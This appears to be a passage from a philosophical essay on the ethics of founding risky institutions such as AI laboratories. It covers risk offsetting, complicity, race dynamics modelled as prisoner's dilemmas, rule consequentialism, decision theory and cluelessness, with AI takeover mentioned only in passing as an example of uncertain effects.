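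He is more hopeful that good deeds can offset blame. Someone who donates a kidney mainly to make up for eating meat, but partly out of concern for the recipient, may deserve enough praise to outweigh the blame. If the donor cared only about having a clean moral record, the donation would deserve no praise. On this view, founders who add one danger and then work hard to reduce other dangers might be no worse as people, though they still wronged those they endangered. Anyone who thinks offsetting can remove the wrong itself has to explain why a large enough donation would not make murder permissible.

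Barry and Cullity (2021) make a narrower claim about risk in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, their later reply to the philosopher Orri Stefansson, they describe Meg, whose motorboat releases a toxin into a river that people drink from. She also runs a machine that removes as much toxin as her boat adds. She may change who falls ill, since the toxin ends up in different places, but she doesn't make anyone more likely to fall ill. They compare this to shaking a bag of numbered balls just before a draw that decides who will suffer some harm, which probably changes the victim without worsening anyone's prospects. Meg is therefore more like the parent who collects her child than like Jeff.

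Other ways of keeping the total constant are harder to justify morally. In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, Berkey explains that Barry and Cullity test a set of actions against several baselines. The *Standard Baseline* is the risk people would face without any of the actions. The *Moralized Baseline* includes any protective action the agent already had a duty to perform. The *Attributional Baseline* leaves out risks that other people would have imposed if the agent had not stopped them. The table shows how much toxin each set of actions adds relative to each baseline.

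| What a boater does | Standard | Moralized | Attributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 100 units and removes 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 100 and removes 100 that the town had already paid him to remove | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Adds 100 and pays his neighbour Ned not to add 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Barry and Cullity would permit only the boater in the top row. They distinguish *sequestering*, which removes a danger from the environment, from *forestalling*, which stops someone else from adding one. They think forestalling generally can't make one's own risky act permissible.

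A laboratory that displaces reckless rivals is an example of forestalling. Without the laboratory, the risk would be 13%, including two points from work that the rivals would take over. The Attributional Baseline excludes those two points, so the comparison is with a risk of 11%. On that baseline, the laboratory imposes one point of risk, even though its net impact is to lower risk by one point. It could offset the risk it imposes by destroying old virus stocks, unless it already had a duty to destroy them.

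Berkey agrees that the boater shouldn't profit from Ned's bad intentions, but he thinks a complete ban on forestalling can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, and the boater and Ned would each add 100 by boating. The boater can remove 100 units for $100 or pay Ned $50 to stay at home. If the boater spends $100 on removal, Ned goes boating and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If he pays Ned and spends the other $50 on removing 50 units, it ends up with 1,050. Barry and Cullity's view permits only the first option, even though it leaves more toxin in the river.

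On Berkey's alternative, the boater must spend at least what it would cost to remove all of his own toxin, and should spend it in whatever way reduces the danger most. If no machine can remove the toxin, he may not go boating. Likewise, the laboratory may not spend less on safety because its rivals are reckless, and it may not create a risk that nothing could remove. A consequentialist would object to that last restriction because, if the boater would release only 90 units in place of Ned's 100, forbidding the exchange leaves the people downstream worse off.

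Offsetting is harder to defend when it helps people other than those put at risk. Greg, another of Barry and Cullity's boaters, pollutes one river and cleans another. The total amount of toxin stays the same, but people on the first river are in more danger, and helping strangers doesn't obviously answer their complaint. Stefansson thinks carbon offsetting resembles this case. Barry and Cullity reply that nobody can predict who will gain or lose from carbon that mixes in the atmosphere, so nobody's prospects get worse. They concede that offsets often take effect later than emissions, but calculate that if the expected harm from a lifetime's emissions is six months of life, offsetting with a one-year delay reduces it to about four hours.

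A long delay would matter more for a laboratory. If a laboratory adds two percentage points of risk over the next ten years and removes three over the following ninety, the century becomes safer, but people near the end of their lives bear the extra danger and get almost none of the benefit. Consequentialists can accept this trade, but for those who accept moral constraints, the laboratory is in Greg's position.

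### Helping others do wrong

An institution can also be open to criticism for what it helps others do. Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) identifies four factors that determine how much blame a helper deserves for complicity: how bad the main wrongdoing is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A helper who knowingly contributes is complicit even without sharing that purpose.

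A summary entitled *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

The size of a contribution depends partly on how close it is to the harm in the causal chain and on whether the helper can reverse it. However large the contribution, someone who bears no responsibility for making it deserves no blame.

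One of their cases concerns aid agencies after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. More than a million people fled to camps in neighbouring Zaire. Many had killed nobody and needed food and medical care to survive. But leaders of the genocide controlled many of the camps, took some of the aid, and prepared to attack Rwanda again. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew late that year, while many other agencies stayed.

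Suppose we score badness and shared purpose from 0 to 100, and responsibility and contribution from 0 to 1. The genocide leaders' plans score 100 for badness, and an agency's supplies contribute 0.05. In the first weeks, with cholera spreading and little known about who ran the camps, the agency's responsibility might be 0.2. It doesn't share the leaders' purpose, so its score is 0.2 × 100 × 0.05 = 1. Once it knows where the supplies are going, its responsibility rises to 1 and its score to 5, although it is delivering the same food. A trader who knowingly supplies the same amount and strongly supports the killers scores 5 for the supplies plus 80 for shared purpose, a total of 85.

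A score of 5 doesn't mean the agency should leave. Lepora and Goodin think complicity is wrong in itself but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. The agency has to weigh its contribution to future killings against the lives it saves, and look for ways to reduce that contribution, such as taking control of food distribution away from the camp leaders. *Mopping Up, Keeping Down, and Propping Up*, a chapter on aid under authoritarian regimes, distinguishes three roles: dealing with the suffering a regime causes, distributing aid on the regime's biased terms, and serving its wider political interests. An agency might accept the first role and refuse the others.

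Consequentialists would compare only the deaths the aid prevents with those it enables. They may find the formula's final term especially odd, because it doesn't depend on how bad the wrongdoing is. A responsible helper who fully supports a petty theft gets the same extra blame as one who fully supports a genocide, unless the score for shared purpose already reflects how bad the purpose is. The other factors still make a useful checklist for an institution. If a laboratory knowingly sells equipment to a reckless rival and spends the profits on vaccines, it may lower the total risk and still be complicit in what the rival does.

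### The paralysis argument

Counting harms that other people go on to cause creates a problem for moral constraints against doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that even driving to the supermarket slightly changes the timing of many people's journeys. A difference of milliseconds can change which child a couple conceives, and everything that child later does is then an indirect effect of the drive. Over the centuries, these effects will include many deaths and rescues that would not otherwise have happened.

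They compare this to being paid a dollar to roll a pair of mysterious dice that will either save someone's life or kill someone. People who accept constraints should refuse to roll, because the chance of saving one person doesn't make up for the chance of killing another. By the same reasoning, they should also refuse to drive to the shop.

Suppose the unforeseeable effects of an action will save *X* lives and cost *X* lives in expectation, and that harms one does weigh *k* times as much as benefits. The action then scores

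X − kX = −(k − 1)X.

If *k* is 2, the score is −*X*. Someone who sits still only allows the same deaths and rescues, so the harms get no extra weight and the score is *X* − *X* = 0. Since *X* is far larger than any foreseeable effect, this implies that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd and conclude that some part of the usual view of constraints has to change.

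One reply is that unforeseeable effects are morally irrelevant, but "unforeseeable" can't just mean "below some fixed probability". If pressing a button might kill one person, the chance could be too small to matter, but the same chance would surely matter if the button might kill a million people.

Another reply is that harm doesn't count as yours if it comes about through someone else's free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen give the counterexample of an arms trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictator. The dictator will do the killing and could buy the weapons elsewhere, but they think the trader should still refuse. *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* responds that people who blame the trader don't blame every supply chain that made the killings possible. This distinction seems promising because the trader can foresee who will use the weapons and for what, while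 a shopper can't foresee anything similar.

MacAskill and Mogensen also imagine a box of unknown machinery with a button that, if pressed, will somehow kill a particular member of an audience. Pressing the button is clearly killing that person, however long and obscure the chain of causes. But the example shows only that a complicated chain doesn't excuse someone who knows the result.

People who accept the ambulance case can also reply that the drive to the shop doesn't make anyone worse off in expectation. Others object that sitting still can also be a way of killing. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until she suffocates, you have killed her, not merely allowed her to die. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual, though they aren't certain that their argument requires people to stay still.

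Their own solution is to aim at improving the very long-term future, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected benefits of such an action are on the same scale as its unforeseeable harms, so the harms no longer automatically outweigh them. An institution that works to prevent catastrophe might therefore be allowed to act when a shopper is not. But only actions with that aim are allowed, so people would have to devote their whole lives to improving the long-term future.

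The argument also matters for critics who count an institution's second-order harms but not its second-order benefits. Suppose an institution makes its rivals hurry, which adds three points of risk, and prompts new laws, which remove five, for a net reduction of two points. Someone who gives harms double weight would count six points of harm against five of benefit, and could still object. But someone who gives the benefits no weight would have to object to almost anything, including efforts to stop the institution. A campaign against it may draw newcomers to the technology, and a regulator who closes it may send its staff to worse employers.

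Arguably, second-order harms should be treated more leniently than direct ones. Byrne's *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die* describes a gunslinger who is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and a revolver with eight chambers. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers, which raises Ben's risk of death from 50% to 67%. She has made Ben more likely to die, but she hasn't made it more likely that *she* will kill him. Byrne thinks people can legitimately offset risks of this kind. An institution that makes its rivals hurry resembles Annie, so on his view it might be able to offset that harm with the laws it prompts. The arms trader's case suggests that this leniency has limits, at least when the institution can foresee what its rivals will do.

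These weightings can affect whether the institution acts permissibly, but not its net effect on risk. If rivals' haste adds three points and new laws remove five, the risk is two points lower. A critic can still call the institution's conduct wrong, but not on the grounds that it raised the risk.

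## Judging the policy instead of the single institution

An institution may lower the risk and wrong nobody, yet reason in a way that would be disastrous if every similar institution did the same. Suppose its founders conclude that the world is safer with it than without it, and the founders of each rival conclude the same about theirs. They may all be right about the difference their own institution makes, while the field as a whole becomes far more dangerous. A critic who raises this objection is judging a *policy*, a way of deciding that many institutions share, rather than one institution's decision.

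### Two laboratories that trust themselves more

Alpha and Beta are laboratories that could each race to build a powerful technology or hold back until people understand it better. Both care only about keeping the risk of catastrophe as low as possible, not about money, fame or which of them finishes first. However, they estimate that risk differently.

| | Alpha's estimate | Beta's estimate |
|---|---|---|
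| Both hold back | 5% | 5% |
| Only Alpha races | 4% | 20% |
| Only Beta races | 20% | 4% |
| Both race | 15% | 15% |

Alpha believes it would handle the technology well. It thinks the world would be slightly safer if it raced alone than if both laboratories held back, because it could use its lead to protect everyone from careless newcomers. It thinks Beta would do this badly. Beta has the same confidence in itself and the same doubts about Alpha.

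If Beta holds back, Alpha can lower the risk from 5% to 4% by racing. If Beta races, Alpha can lower it from 20% to 15% by racing too. Alpha should therefore race whatever Beta does, and Beta reasons the same way. Both race, and the risk is 15%, although both agree that it would have been 5% if neither had raced. Each can say that its own racing lowers the risk by five points, given what the other is doing, but together they have raised it by ten points.

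This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. In the usual examples, each player wants something for itself, such as money or a shorter prison sentence. Alpha and Beta want the same thing, and their dilemma comes entirely from their disagreement about what would happen if only one of them raced.

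To see why, suppose the two laboratories shared one set of estimates, and racing by either one still lowered the risk whatever the other did. If both began by holding back, the risk would fall when Alpha started to race, and fall again when Beta joined in. Both racing would then be safer than both holding back, so there would be no dilemma. If they agreed that Alpha was the safer laboratory, Beta would hold back while Alpha raced, and the risk would be 4%. If they settled on the midpoint of their estimates, and put the risk at 12% whenever only one of them raced, each would hold back whatever the other did. Holding back would mean a risk of 5% rather than 12% if the other held back, and 12% rather than 15% if the other raced.

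A much smaller concession would help. If Alpha gives Beta's figures a weight of *w* and its own a weight of 1 − *w*, it puts the risk at 4 + 16*w* per cent if it races alone, and at 20 − 16*w* per cent if Beta does. Once *w* is above 1/16, or about 6 per cent, Alpha would rather hold back as long as Beta does too. Above 5/16, or about 31 per cent, it would hold back even if Beta raced. If both laboratories are between these values, each wants to do whatever the other does, and will hold back if it is confident that the other will. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma defecting has to be the best choice whatever the other player does. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* stresses this requirement in disputing the usual description of competition in AI.

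Alpha might have good evidence that it is safer, such as a better record in independent inspections, and it could show that evidence to Beta. If Alpha has only confidence in its own people, it should notice that Beta is equally confident for the same kind of reason.

### A third laboratory that will not stop

Now suppose there is a third laboratory, Gamma, which is careless and will race whatever the other two do. If they hold back, it is certain to finish. If they race, it will probably lose, but its presence will make them hurry a little more.

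| Alpha's estimates | Without Gamma | With Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha and Beta hold back | 5% | 25% |
| Only Alpha races (against Gamma) | 4% | 10% |
| Only Beta races (against Gamma) | 20% | 22% |
| Alpha and Beta both race | 15% | 17% |

Racing is still better for Alpha whatever Beta does, but the risk of catastrophe is now lower when both laboratories race (17%) than when both hold back (25%). The objection no longer applies, because racing is the better policy even when both follow it.

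That result depends on Gamma's ability as well as its determination. If Gamma finishes with probability *p* when the others hold back, the risk is (5 + 20*p*)%. With *p* at 30%, the risk is 11%, and Alpha and Beta should still prefer that both hold back. They should prefer both racing only if *p* is above 60%.

Alpha and Beta could also share their safety research and go only as fast as they need to stay ahead of Gamma, which might bring the risk down to 12%. Gamma's existence is a reason for a careful institution to stay ahead of it, but not for Alpha and Beta to race each other.

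### Judging acts by rules

Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows the rules with the best results. Hooker (2020) defends a version of this view in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, in which an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would produce the greatest expected value if most people internalised it. The risk is 5% if Alpha and Beta both follow the rule "hold back", and 15% if both follow the rule "race if you think you are the safer laboratory".

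Hooker's reasons for relying on rules in everyday decisions apply here too. People tend to underestimate the harm their own plans may do to others. And nobody could rely on promises if people were expected to break them whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best. Similarly, Beta could not rely on Alpha's pledge to hold back if Alpha would abandon it as soon as its own estimates favoured racing.

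It is hard to know what to do when others ignore the rule. David Lyons objected in 1965 that rule consequentialism would unfairly require people to make large sacrifices that did no good because nobody else was making them. More recently, Douglas Portmore argued that nobody would have sufficient reason to make such a sacrifice. On Alpha's figures, holding back while Beta races raises the risk from 15% to 20%, so its sacrifice would make things worse.

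Parfit replied to Portmore that the best rules must work well at different levels of acceptance, and that one of them would be not to make sacrifices that do no good. Hooker's code also includes an overriding rule to prevent disasters, which could release Alpha from its duty to hold back. But Alpha and Beta could each cite that rule before anyone had started to race, and the risk would return to 15%. The exception would have to depend on something both can observe, such as whether the other has started racing, rather than on each laboratory's opinion of itself.

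Rule consequentialists also disagree about how many people they should imagine accepting the rules. Hooker and Fletcher explain in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* that fixed-rate versions assess rules at one level of acceptance below 100%, such as the 90% Hooker has used, while variable-rate versions assess them at every level. If each of ten laboratories independently has a 90% chance of following a rule, there is only a 35% chance that all ten will, and a single exception may be enough for a catastrophe. Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, treats this as part of a wider problem, since the best code also depends on how people will teach and enforce it. For example, the value of a rule to hold back as long as others do depends on how well people can check that the others are holding back.

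In *Second Order Consequentialism*, Nilekani (2022) drops the assumption that morality must consist of rules and asks which moral theory would have the best results if we adopted it. He argues that we are blameworthy for failing to join the right kind of group effort, but not merely for contributing less than perfectly. On this view, Alpha might deserve blame for refusing to negotiate with Beta, even if racing was its best option once negotiation was impossible.

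### Finding out who will co-operate

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, starts from the ideas that each person should produce the best results they can in their circumstances and that any group of people should produce the best results it can. He finds these ideas equally compelling and argues that no traditional utilitarian theory can account for both.

*Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a short exposition, uses Regan's example of Whiff and Poof to show a problem with act utilitarianism. Each can push or not push. If both push, they produce 10 units of good. If neither pushes, they produce 6, and if only one does, they produce none. When neither pushes, each has done the best thing given what the other did, because pushing alone would have lost all 6 units. Both have therefore done what act utilitarianism requires, but they have missed the better result. A rule requiring everyone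 to push achieves that result if both follow it, but someone who follows it alone produces nothing.

Under Regan's *co-operative utilitarianism*, each agent should first identify the others who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best results. The agent should then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. If Whiff and Poof both follow this theory, they both push. If Poof refuses to co-operate and doesn't push, Whiff doesn't push either, and they still get 6 units. Regan found a similar idea in the work of Roy Harrod, who had asked in 1936 whether the gain from a practice would be large enough if only conscientious people followed it.

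The first step looks circular, since Whiff's willingness may depend on Poof's and vice versa. Jonathan Harrison dismissed Harrod's suggestion as either circular or self-contradictory, and Regan spends two difficult chapters arguing that it is neither.

Unlike Whiff and Poof, Alpha and Beta also disagree about what each combination is worth. Alpha thinks the best plan is for Alpha to race while Beta holds back, and Beta thinks the reverse is best. If each sincerely did its part in the plan it thought best, both would race. They first have to agree on a plan that neither thinks is ideal. Both holding back is an obvious candidate, because each rates it only one point below its favourite.

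In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) asks whether people who all do what is right are guaranteed to achieve the best result they could achieve together. His *multi-agent consequentialism* uses game theory to extend act consequentialism to situations where the result depends on several people's choices. He concludes that such a theory can guarantee the best joint result in a broad class of cases but not in another important class, and he doesn't consider this limit fatal to consequentialism.

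The methods he examines include comparing options by their expected, best or worst results. None of these would help Alpha and Beta while each uses only its own figures, because racing has the better best case (4% against 5%), the better worst case (15% against 20%), and the better expected result for any fixed probability that the other will race.

### Choices that go together

That last comparison treats Beta's choice as independent of Alpha's, which may be a mistake if the two laboratories reason alike. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a woman and her psychological twin, who both know that they reason in the same way. They must choose whether to co-operate or defect, in separate rooms and without communicating. If both co-operate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other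 gets nothing.

Under *causal decision theory*, the woman should choose the act that will cause the best results. Her choice can't affect her twin's, and defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she should defect. Her twin comes to the same conclusion, and each leaves with $1,000.

According to *evidential decision theory*, she should choose the act she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. That act is co-operating, because learning that she had co-operated would be strong evidence that her twin had too.

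*Functional decision theory* treats her decision as the output of a procedure, and asks which output would have the best results. Her twin uses the same procedure and will reach the same conclusion, so both should co-operate. In a related case, someone predicts an agent's choice by building an accurate model of how she reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other.

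Evidential and functional decision theory can lead to different recommendations when two choices are correlated only because they share a cause. Suppose laboratories tend to race when computer chips are cheap. If Alpha doesn't know the price of chips, its own decision to race is evidence that they are cheap and that Beta is racing too. Alpha should weigh this evidence under evidential decision theory but not under functional decision theory, because the link doesn't come from a shared way of reasoning.

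Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning particular facts about its own situation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes functional decision theory as a generalisation of it. If Alpha had chosen a policy before knowing which laboratory it would be, it would have had no reason to trust Alpha more than Beta and would have wanted both to hold back.

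The twins are an extreme case, but holding back can be the better choice even with a weaker connection between Alpha's and Beta's decisions. Let *c* be the probability that Beta makes the same choice as Alpha, whichever choice Alpha makes. If Alpha treats its own choice as evidence of Beta's, then on its own figures without Gamma, the risk is 20 − 15*c* per cent if it holds back and 4 + 11*c* per cent if it races. Holding back is better once *c* is above 16/26, or about 62%. If *c* is 80%, the risk is 8% if Alpha holds back and 12.8% if it races.

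Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because Alpha's decision doesn't change what Beta does. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that functional decision theory gives "insane recommendations" in several cases, including the twins case. But even a causal decision theorist can advise Alpha to hold back if Beta is watching and will respond in kind, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can adjust their speed at any time.

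Real laboratories have different owners, laws and finances, so we shouldn't assume that *c* is close to 100%. But they may be most alike in the arguments that persuade them. If Alpha races because it trusts itself more than it trusts its rivals, it can expect other safety-minded laboratories to race for the same reason.

### Carlsmith's reply

In 2025, Joe Carlsmith considered this argument in footnotes to his explanation of why he was going to work at Anthropic, which he thinks does more good than harm in expectation. If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma that everyone should co-ordinate to avoid, a decision theory that counts correlated choices might imply that Anthropic should follow the policy it wants all participants to follow, and stop racing.

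Carlsmith grants that reading for the sake of argument. He replies that some current and potential participants profess beliefs and intentions suggesting they would charge ahead even if everyone else agreed to stop. Their choices are not suitably correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't influence them by choosing restraint. He adds that under some decision theories, perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy those rivals *would* adopt if they had better views, but he finds that less natural.

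In another footnote, he applies similar reasoning to people who join an institution that does more harm than good. Even if joining would have good results, they may need to ask how their choice relates to other people's, and what policy they would have chosen if they had known less. He doesn't try to settle the general question, but he has a fairly strong intuition that at least some of the people he knows at such institutions are right to be there.

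His reply is convincing about Gamma, since Alpha's choice is no evidence of what Gamma will do. But Alpha's choice may be correlated with Beta's. Under Regan's procedure, Alpha should look for the best plan for itself and Beta, given that Gamma will race. Gamma's refusal to stop therefore justifies a policy of racing only if restraint by all the willing laboratories would be worse than racing by all of them and they can't agree on a better plan, such as a slower joint effort.

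On the earlier figures, that would take a more than 60% chance that at least one unwilling actor will finish if the others hold back. A single actor with a 70% chance is enough. If each actor independently has a 20% chance, five are needed, and if each has a 5% chance, eighteen are needed. These numbers are minimums, because extra reckless competitors would also make it more dangerous for Alpha and Beta to race. Pointing to one reckless rival is not enough without an estimate of its chances. If Alpha and Beta both treat a rival with a 30% chance as a sufficient reason to race, they produce a risk of 17% instead of 11%.

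It is also hard to know who would race regardless. While everyone is racing, an actor that would never stop behaves just like one that would stop if the others did. Suppose Alpha thinks Gamma is equally likely to be either type. Watching Gamma race gives Alpha no evidence about which it is, because both types would race. Alpha could learn more if it and Beta offered to stop under mutual inspection. If the type that never stops would always refuse, and the more co-operative type would refuse only 20% of the time, a refusal should raise Alpha's estimate that Gamma would race regardless from 50% to 83%.

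What companies say they would do is weaker evidence than how they respond to a real offer. One company may announce that nothing will stop it because it wants to impress investors or discourage regulators. Another may promise to stop if everyone else does because it expects never to have to keep the promise.

The failure of an earlier appeal is also hard to interpret. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, called on all AI laboratories to pause training for six months. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that none did, because none could be confident that the others would follow. If that explanation is right, the failure is little evidence of which laboratories would race whatever the others did, because even those willing to stop together would have carried on.

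A better test would be to offer a pause that met Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful one, as quoted in Lawfare. Several well-funded laboratories in different countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. A laboratory that was only waiting for its rivals to stop would have good reason to accept.

An actor that refused to restrain itself voluntarily might still obey a law. Carlsmith's reply concerns what one laboratory's restraint can achieve through correlated choices, and he supports enforceable limits on everyone. If Alpha and Beta can persuade governments to stop Gamma, it no longer matters whether Gamma's reasoning resembles theirs, and they again face a choice between 5% and 15%.

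## Unknown effects and convenient arguments

Alpha and Beta each had a complete table of figures, but real founders have to guess how rivals and governments will react over many years, and a small error can turn a reduction in risk into an increase. Philosophers call the extreme case *cluelessness*, which means having no good reason to think an act's effects are better or worse overall than those of the alternative. This uncertainty also makes self-deception easy, because founders who want to go ahead can usually find a respectable argument that nobody can prove wrong.

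### Simple and complex cluelessness

James Lenman set out the problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) adds a story that may be true. Johann Kühberger, a cathedral musician, reportedly told a priest that when he and Hitler were boys, he had saved Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Even trivial acts, like driving to the supermarket, have such distant effects, so we can foresee only a tiny part of what any act causes. Lenman concluded that consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right.

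Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that distant effects don't fade away or cancel out. Effects on who is born don't fade, because each new person goes on to affect others. They don't cancel out either. If an act had 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be one unit of good or of harm, the total would typically be about 100 units from zero.

Greaves thinks that unforeseeable effects can cancel out *in expectation*. For any story in which helping an old woman across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which failing to help her does. If both stories have the same probability, they make no difference to the choice. Lenman would object that this relies on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can contradict itself. If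 someone takes a book from an unfamiliar shelf, it gives a probability of a half that the book is red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are red and nine other colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be right, because without one we couldn't draw conclusions from medical trials.

She calls these cases *simple*. In a *complex* case, there are specific reasons to think that each option's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better than the other's, and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight. *The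 Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

An institution's effect on catastrophic risk is a complex case by her definition. Some of the race models described earlier imply that a careful new laboratory will calm its rivals, while others imply that it will alarm them, and each conclusion has its own assumptions and evidence. If we consider only catastrophes in the next hundred years, we can ignore the dictators of the distant future, but we still don't know which race model to believe. Miguel offers his rule about sequences of actions as a solution, but it still excludes too much.

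Greaves points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. She therefore suggests that the anxiety some donors feel may be excessive or have a different source.

Mogensen draws a more radical conclusion. He compares the bed-net charity with one that grants wishes to sick children. If even a minute change in the risk of human extinction matters more than all the lives the nets save directly, a donor needs to know which charity makes extinction less likely, and nobody knows this. Under a decision rule he finds plausible, a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets. He expects much the same for projects aimed directly at preventing extinction, because there is so little evidence that they work. Mogensen is still inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities,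 but he can't find a convincing decision theory that supports them without understating our ignorance.

### A net impact between −3 and +2 points

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 13% without a proposed laboratory. The laboratory would make rivals hurry, which would add between 1 and 4 percentage points to the risk, and it would prompt laws that remove between 2 and 4. Its net effect could be anywhere from −3 points (1 − 4) to +2 points (4 − 2), and the evidence doesn't favour any part of either range.

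To calculate an *expected value*, the founders need a single set of probabilities. One analyst treats the top and bottom of each range as equally likely. Haste then adds 2.5 points on average and the laws remove 3, so the expected net impact is −0.5 and the founders should go ahead. Another analyst distinguishes two ways rivals could hurry, by cutting tests or by hiding results, and two ways a law could fall short, through weak wording or poor enforcement. This gives her three possibilities for each effect, which she treats as equally likely. Haste now adds (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3 points and the laws remove (2 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2.67, so the expected net impact is +0.33 and the founders should stop. As with the colour of the book, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

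Some philosophers think the founders should settle on a best estimate anyway. Greaves allows that this may be right, while Mogensen calls it naive. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) attributes the discomfort of such choices to the fragility of the estimate, which a little more evidence could change a lot. That is a reason to look for more evidence first. Suppose a year's research would reveal whether the laboratory's net effect on risk is −3 or +2 points, with each equally likely. Founding it immediately lowers the expected risk by half a point. Waiting, and founding it only if the answer is −3, lowers the expected risk by 1.5 points, so the founders should wait unless the delay itself would raise the expected risk by more than a point.

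The alternative is for the founders to use *imprecise probabilities*. They keep every set of probabilities that their evidence allows and calculate the expected net impact under each. They then need a rule for choosing when the results conflict.

| Rule | Verdict on the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Expected value, using the first analyst's probabilities | Found it |
| Maximality: an option is permissible unless another is better on every estimate | Either choice is permissible |
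| Restrictive: an option is impermissible if another is better on any estimate | Neither choice is permissible |
| Supervaluation: a verdict is definite only if all the estimates agree on it | No definite answer |
| Worst case: choose the option whose worst estimate is least bad | Don't found it (13% against 15%) |

Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best captures how such choices feel, because one option may be right even though there is no fact about which one. Mogensen's argument uses the maximality rule, which gives more guidance when an option does well on every estimate. Suppose the founders could instead set up an inspectorate that would lower the risk by between 0.5 and 1 point. Doing nothing would then be impermissible, because the inspectorate is better on every estimate. The laboratory would still be permissible, because it lowers the risk by 3 points on some estimates.

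Mogensen illustrates a weakness of the maximality rule with a pair of bets devised by Adam Elga. In an equivalent case, one grant lowers the risk by 1.5 points if a bill passes and raises it by 1 point if the bill fails. A second grant raises the risk by 1 point if the bill passes and lowers it by 1.5 points if the bill fails. A donor who makes both grants lowers the risk by half a point whatever happens. But if the probability that the bill passes could be anything from 10% to 90%, the maximality rule allows the donor to decline to make the first grant and then decline to make the second.

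The worst-case rule favours not founding the laboratory, as precaution seems to, but this result depends on knowing the risk without it. Suppose the risk is 10% without the laboratory and 12% with it if rivals are calm, but 18% without it and 15% with it if they are reckless. The laboratory's net effect is still +2 or −3 percentage points, but the worst case is now 18% without it and 15% with it, so under the same rule the founders should go ahead. Mogensen objects that rationality can't require people to act as if the worst estimate were always correct, though it may permit them to.

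### Effects nobody has thought of

These calculations assume that the founders can list the relevant possibilities. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that they can't. Some possibilities haven't occurred to anyone, and people can describe others only in broad terms such as "misaligned AI takes over". He calls this *unawareness*, and his argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial altruistic grounds, we need reason to think that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
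2. If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we can't say which act the idealised version would favour.
3. Our picture is that coarse for every pair of acts.

If he is right, nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer one act over another. Other moral reasons, such as those against dishonesty, still apply.

A year earlier, DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applied this reasoning to research on controlling AI systems whose goals may be wrong. He assumed the research could change the probability of an AI takeover by anywhere from −2 to +1 percentage points. It might work as intended and inspire others, or it might speed up AI development and make companies complacent. He says he made these numbers up, and that this illustrates his point, since no evidence supports a narrower range. He also worries that the considerations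 we know about are a biased sample. People who like to act may think of more reasons for acting, as someone who has spent years planning a laboratory probably has.

DiGiovanni's argument covers all value in the universe, including whether a future run by humans would be better than one run by AI. Whether a laboratory raises the risk of catastrophe this century is a narrower question, and much of the unawareness he describes doesn't apply to it. But his range of −2 to +1 concerns risk alone, and it still leaves open whether the effect is negative or positive.

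Some critics reply that we should treat the unknown effects as cancelling out because we don't know whether they help or harm. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one new effect should change our expectations about the rest, so they can't stay perfectly balanced. Richard Ngo objects that ordinary decisions also involve coarse models and unknown effects, yet we aren't clueless about them. DiGiovanni replies that we are clueless only if the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland* answers that it is unclear when a model becomes too coarse to trust, and that in at least some contrived cases a person can still be justified in preferring one act. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that the challenge is serious but recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular acts.

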